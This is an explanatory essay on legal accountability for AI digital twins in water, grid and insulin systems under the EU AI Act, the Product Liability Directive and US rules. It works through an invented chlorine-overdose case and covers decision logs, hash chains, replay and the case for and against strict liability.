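Someone injured by a dose that a digital twin chose may want compensation, and may also want somebody to explain what happened and face consequences. Two European Union laws from 2024 address these needs. The AI Act sets duties for organisations that make or use AI, and the Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective software. As of early December 2026, the parts of both laws that matter most for twins have not yet taken effect. The United States has no general federal law on either subject, so accountability there depends on the sector, the state and, for medical devices, the kind of approval the device has.

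### When a twin is high-risk

The AI Act reserves most of its duties for high-risk systems. A medical twin is high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Closed-loop insulin systems need this assessment because EU device law puts closed-loop treatment in its highest risk class. A pump that only follows rules its engineers wrote may fall outside the Act, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate its output (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's copy of the amended text).

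A utility's twin is high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, redefined "safety component". A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only improves performance, efficiency or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

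The exception seems to cover the chlorine twin. A vendor could truthfully sell it as a way to save chemicals, but a malfunction could make a town's water unsafe. Draft guidelines the European Commission published two months before the amendment support a narrower reading. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the guidelines cover only systems that directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and exclude tools for optimising cost or performance. The Act's preamble also describes safety components of infrastructure as unnecessary for the system to function. By that description, an alarm that monitors the chlorine level could be high-risk while the twin that sets the dose is not. The amended text makes this result hard to defend, but the question remains open until a court rules.

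In the European Commission's examples, an AI pressure sensor for drinking water is high-risk, but a program that warns a grid control room of a coming outage is not, partly because it leaves the response to the operator. An advisory tool like GridOptions might avoid high-risk status for the same reason. However, the law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, in the Commission's view, human involvement alone does not rule out high-risk status, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose.

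Under the draft guidelines, the utility must also be a "critical entity", a status that governments assign under a separate directive. McCann FitzGerald points out that a utility need not tell its vendor that it has this status. The same twin could therefore be high-risk at one waterworks but not at another, and the vendor might not know which applies unless the contract demands compliance.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year.

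### Duties, deadlines and exemptions

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, make it log events automatically and design it so that people can oversee it. Sharma and Pursiainen's *Resilience Meets Autonomy* notes that this does not prohibit fully automated operation. The deployer must follow the instructions for use and, according to SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Both must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

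A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities. The provider then has up to 15 days to report it, or 10 if someone has died. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, as the compliance site Standard Intelligence also notes. An incident can be serious even if the AI caused the harm indirectly, for example when a doctor followed its wrong analysis. The rule applies only if harm occurs, so nobody has to report a bad chlorine dose under it if an operator corrects the dose before it reaches a tap. Reports under the Act will therefore not provide the counts of near misses that working plants have failed to publish.

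Other reporting rules overlap with these. Most reports about medical devices will still go through the existing device system. A critical entity must also notify its own authority of a significant disruption, normally within 24 hours. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists several such sets of rules that the Commission tries to reconcile in its draft guidance on incidents.

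The Act gives less to people affected by a utility's twin than to regulators. Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI, but it exempts critical infrastructure. The residents on the hill with low water pressure could not use it to ask why the twin had chosen their district, and would have to persuade a regulator to ask instead.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for utilities and on 2 August 2028 for medical devices. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems was ready, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The Commission must decide by August 2027 where existing product laws, such as those on medical devices, already give enough protection to replace some of the Act's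 duties.

Systems already in use are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same model, so a vendor that sells its first chlorine twin in November 2027 could keep selling that design for years without meeting the new requirements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

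A breach of the main duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, none of which goes to the person harmed.

### Compensation in the European Union

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules. Both impose strict liability, which means a claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless.

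The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a computer at the waterworks or in the cloud. A manufacturer is liable for defects introduced by updates under its control, and for failing to supply an update that safety requires. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to learn after sale. A vendor therefore cannot escape liability merely because its twin learned dangerous behaviour at the customer's site, which makes the responsibility gap much less of a problem in practice.

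Proving a defect in a twin would be hard for someone who has never seen its code. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in an understandable form. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes a defect. It can also presume a defect, or a causal link, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant may rebut these presumptions.

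Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury or the loss of private property. A factory that loses a day's production needs a different legal basis. Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although individual countries may remove this defence. The Commission proposed another directive in 2022 to help people who claim that somebody was careless with AI, but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims still depend on national law.

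### The rules in the United States

In September 2025, Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the American electricity sector and expected standards to lag behind adoption. Grid companies must still follow general rules, whatever software they use. A breach of NERC's reliability standards, which include a requirement for certified operators, can cost more than $1 million a day. Companies must also authorise and document software changes on their more important control systems. That requirement is for cybersecurity, so an update with a wrong line rating could still satisfy it. The standards generally apply at 100 kilovolts and above, which leaves the feeder twin to state regulators.

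US federal drinking-water rules limit the running annual average of chlorine to 4 milligrams per litre, so a few hours at a higher level may not break the limit. The Environmental Protection Agency's 1999 guidelines for licensing operators call for a certified person to make any treatment decision that affects public health. A state would have to decide whether a certified operator who only sets limits for the digital twin is making those decisions.

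Medical devices have the most detailed rules. Software that advises a clinician can fall outside the FDA's authority if the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not rely primarily on the software. This exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or continuous sensor signals, or that advises patients directly. An autonomous twin that controls an insulin pump is a medical device. For pumps that accept commands from a separate controller, the FDA requires a stored record of the drug delivered, commands and confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and connection events. Someone investigating harm involving a twin would need these records, among others.

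For software that changes after sale, the FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. An update outside the plan needs review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for near misses.

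State law mainly governs compensation, but in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of the riskiest devices blocks most claims that a device should have been safer than the FDA required. Devices that reach the market through the lighter procedure, by showing their similarity to an existing device, generally lack this protection. Two patients with similar injuries from different insulin systems could therefore have very different rights to compensation.

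States have begun to regulate AI in infrastructure as well. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires an organisation that lets AI control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework. An investigator could compare the organisation's conduct with its policy, but the requirement does not specify whom an injured person can sue.

The nine cybersecurity agencies' 2025 guidance is not binding, but a court could treat it as evidence of what a careful utility would have done.

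### An overdose after an update

Suppose a water company in the EU installs its chlorine twin in January 2028, after the AI Act's duties for utilities have begun. At 2 a.m. one night in March, the vendor installs an update. The flow meter reports 500 cubic metres an hour, but the new version misreads the figure as 500 litres a second, which is 1,800 cubic metres an hour. The twin is still aiming for 1.2 milligrams per litre, or 1.2 grams per cubic metre, which is within its limits. It should order 1.2 × 500 = 600 grams of chlorine an hour. Instead it orders

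1.2 × 1,800 = 2,160 grams an hour

and the water receives 2,160 ÷ 500 = 4.3 milligrams per litre.

The gate uses the same flow figure and approves the order. All three chlorine analysers read about 4.3, but the twin discards their readings as faulty because they differ from its forecast. An alarm sounds at 2.20. The operator, who has dealt with three false alarms that week, acknowledges it at 2.24 and waits. The day chemist stops the twin at 6 a.m. By then the chlorine has passed through the worn filter of a home dialysis machine and damaged the patient's red blood cells. It has also ruined a batch of cloth at a dye works.

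The patient has a good claim against the vendor. The vendor cannot defend itself by showing that the twin worked properly in January, because the error came from an update under its control. Under the directive, a manufacturer owes the injured person full compensation even if someone else's omission, such as the operator's inaction here, contributed to the harm, although the vendor may then try to recover part of the money from the water company. The dye works cannot use the directive because the cloth was business property. It would have to rely on a contract or prove carelessness.

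If the twin is high-risk, the vendor also has to explain to the authorities why its tests missed the wrong unit. It must inform them before changing the system in any way that could affect the analysis of the causes. The vendor will want to withdraw the update from its other customers at once, so it should first save an exact copy of the faulty version. The water company can stop the twin and return to a fixed dose without destroying any evidence.

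The water company may also face a claim. The directive counts electricity as a product and covers movable goods, which may include tap water. If tap water is covered, the patient could argue that the water was defective without showing how the twin went wrong. The drinking-water regulator could ask why the company let an update go live at night without a trial, why it had no independent relay to cut off the pump, and why it tolerated so many false alarms.

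A contractor's legal position depends on how much it changed the system. If it rewrote the rule for discarding analyser readings, and this was a substantial modification outside the vendor's control, it could become liable as a manufacturer and could take over the provider's duties under the AI Act. Adjusting a setting within the range the vendor allowed probably would not do either. The July amendments require the original provider to give the new provider the necessary documents, technical access and information about known failures, unless the original provider had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Companies that break this rule can now be fined.

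Neither EU law puts a duty on the operator personally. The employer could still discipline the operator, and prosecutors could bring charges under national criminal law if the negligence was serious enough. Before blaming the operator, an investigator should find out what the screen showed, whether the operator had authority to stop the twin, and what the company had told staff to do about repeated alarms.

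Correcting or breaking a unit conversion is hardly a significant design change, so a twin from before December 2027 would probably keep its exemption from the AI Act, even though the change caused the accident. If the twin dated from before the new Product Liability Directive took effect, a court might have to decide whether the update counted as a new product.

In the United States, the four-hour overdose would barely affect the annual average for chlorine. The patient might sue the utility for negligence, but a publicly owned utility could be immune, depending on the state. A product liability claim against the vendor could depend on whether the court treats software as a product, which American courts have not settled.

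### What the record should contain

A bare log entry such as "dose 1.2 mg/L, within limits, alarm acknowledged" would hide the unit error, but an investigator could find it within minutes in a fuller record.

| Part of the record | Entry for the overdose | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Data and sources | Flow meter: 500 cubic metres an hour. Analysers: 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4 mg/L, all discarded | Which evidence was available, with its units and age |
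| State estimate | Flow: 1,800 cubic metres an hour. Chlorine: 1.2 mg/L | Where the estimate departs from the readings |
| Model version | Version 4.2, which the vendor installed at 2 a.m. | Whether the update changed the result |
| Options considered | Doses of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 mg/L, with the predicted level at the nearest tap | Why the twin selected this dose |
| Limits in force | 0.5 to 1.5 mg/L, with the name of the chemist who set them | Whether anyone had also limited the pump's feed rate |
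| Gate result | Pass, using the twin's flow estimate | Whether the gate had independent evidence |
| Approver | None required. The operator acknowledged the alarm at 2.24 | What the operator saw and could do |
| Action | Order to the pump: 2,160 grams an hour, which the pump confirmed | Whether the equipment followed the order |
| Outcome | Laboratory sample at 6.10: 4.3 mg/L. One serious injury | What actually happened to the water |

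The record should include discarded readings and rejected options because they may show that the twin had a warning or a safer choice. It should also include changes to settings, such as the contractor's new rule, and name whoever authorised them. All the clocks need to agree, or an investigator could mistake an alarm that came after the operator's shift for one that came during it.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for these records. Under the Product Liability Directive, a person normally has three years to claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation lasts for ten years from when the product went on the market, or up to 25 if an injury is slow to appear. A company could therefore lawfully delete its logs long before a claim arrived. It might benefit from doing so, because it is unclear whether a court would presume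 a defect when the evidence no longer existed. Storage cost is a poor reason to keep so little, since a twin that acts every 15 minutes makes 35,040 decisions a year, and at 100 kilobytes each, ten years of records would take up about 35 gigabytes.

The water company should hold its own copy of the log. Stewart and colleagues warn that small utilities often cannot negotiate changes to a vendor's product, and that companies supplying digital equipment to the grid may not survive in the long term. If the only copy is on a bankrupt vendor's servers, the patient and the water company may both lose their best evidence.

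### Detecting altered logs

After an accident, somebody may be tempted to edit the log. A hash chain makes this detectable. A hash function turns any record into a short code, called a digest, which changes completely if anyone alters even one character. In TwinGridShield, the grid gate described earlier, Rafy calculates each digest from the new record and the digest before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

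where *r*ₙ is the new record and H is the hash function.

To show the effect, a toy version multiplies the last digest by 10, adds the new record, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new digest. The digest starts at 0, and the records are three chlorine readings in tenths of a milligram per litre.

| Record | Digest with the true readings | Digest after someone changes 43 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
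| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 43 | 66 | 35 |
| 15 | 93 | 74 |

Changing the middle reading also changes the last digest, from 93 to 74. Anyone who had kept the number 93 would know that the log had been changed. A cheat could easily find another set of readings that also gave 93 under this toy rule, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with a proper hash function.

Rafy's test program produced a chain of 4,000 records that passed verification, and changing an earlier approval in a separate test made verification fail. But a person who controls the whole log could change a record and recalculate every later digest, so somebody else has to hold a trusted copy of the latest digest. The water company could send one to its regulator every hour without revealing anything about its operations. Later changes to the records covered by that digest could then be detected, but edits to the most recent hour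 could still go unnoticed.

A hash chain cannot detect an entry that was false from the start. In the invented case, it would preserve the wrong flow of 1,800 cubic metres an hour. It also cannot recover a reading that the software never logged. Rafy's records contain only a digest of the grid's state, which can confirm that a stored copy is genuine but cannot recreate one, so the company has to keep the measurements as well.

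### Replaying the decision

With a complete record, an investigator can rerun the decision. Given the original data, version 4.2 should again order 2,160 grams an hour. If it does not, something is missing from the record. The investigator can then change one thing at a time. With the previous version, the order falls to 600 grams an hour, which points to the update. It also falls to 600 with version 4.2 when the flow is in the right units, which points to the unit conversion. Restoring the contractor's original rule for discarding readings would show whether the twin would have corrected the error had the rule not been changed.

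An exact replay requires the model's parameters as well as its name. A twin that learns may have different parameters every day, so the company has to save them whenever they change. If the program makes random choices, the company also has to save the starting number of the random sequence, because the results depend on it. A language model on a vendor's servers can give different answers to the same request, and the vendor may withdraw the version involved, so the record should include the original output.

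Replay is less reliable for finding out what would have happened to the water or the patient. The twin could predict what the chlorine level at each tap would have been if the operator had stopped the pump at 2.24, but that twin caused the accident, and its prediction might contain the same errors. Investigators should check the prediction against laboratory samples, meters that the twin did not use, and a separate model of the pipes. Replay also cannot show whether a different alarm message would have prompted the operator to act. Only tests with people could provide evidence of that.

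### Who should pay when nobody was careless

The EU makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but a company that merely uses a twin usually has to pay for harm only if somebody proves fault. In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI as well. That proposal did not become law, and the dispute over operators' liability continues.

Supporters of strict liability argue that it gives companies a better reason to prevent accidents. Suppose an extra test of an update costs €20,000 and removes a 1 per cent risk of €5 million in harm. The test is worthwhile because it prevents an expected €50,000 of harm. But if injured people can prove carelessness only one time in five, a vendor that skips the test can expect to pay only €10,000 in damages, so skipping it saves money. Under strict liability the vendor can expect to pay the full €50,000,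 which is more than the price of the test. Supporters also think it fairer for those who profit from a twin to bear the cost of its failures than for a dialysis patient to bear it.

Opponents reply that it is unfair to make a company pay for harm it could not have prevented, as Matthias argued about learning machines. They also fear that small vendors could not get insurance and that hospitals and utilities would avoid useful systems. The concern about avoidance is serious. Suppose a water company's manual dosing harms four people in ten years and a twin would harm two. If victims can rarely prove that an operator was careless, the company pays almost nothing for the four injuries but would pay in full for the two. Strict liability for the twin alone would then encourage the company to keep the more dangerous method.

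The law could avoid this by applying the same rule whether a twin or a person set the dose. A water company would compensate anyone injured by a seriously wrong dose, and could recover the money from the vendor if an update caused the error. Residents can identify the company more easily than the vendor, and the company controls the safeguards at the plant and can spread the cost across its customers. A small utility and its vendor would both need insurance, since a claim against a bankrupt company is worth little.

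Strict liability suits utilities better than hospitals. Tap water should not injure a healthy person, whereas a patient with sepsis may die even after perfect treatment, and it may be impossible to tell whether the dose made any difference. A hospital could be strictly liable for clear malfunctions, such as a pump that delivers ten times the dose shown on its screen, while ordinary negligence rules continued to cover disputed medical judgements.

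Strict liability also makes it easier for a vendor to pay for harm without explaining what caused it. The vendor in the invented case could settle with the patient in a week, on condition that neither side discussed the cause, while other waterworks kept using the same faulty update. A settlement should therefore not affect the duty to give the decision record to the regulator, which could warn the vendor's other customers.
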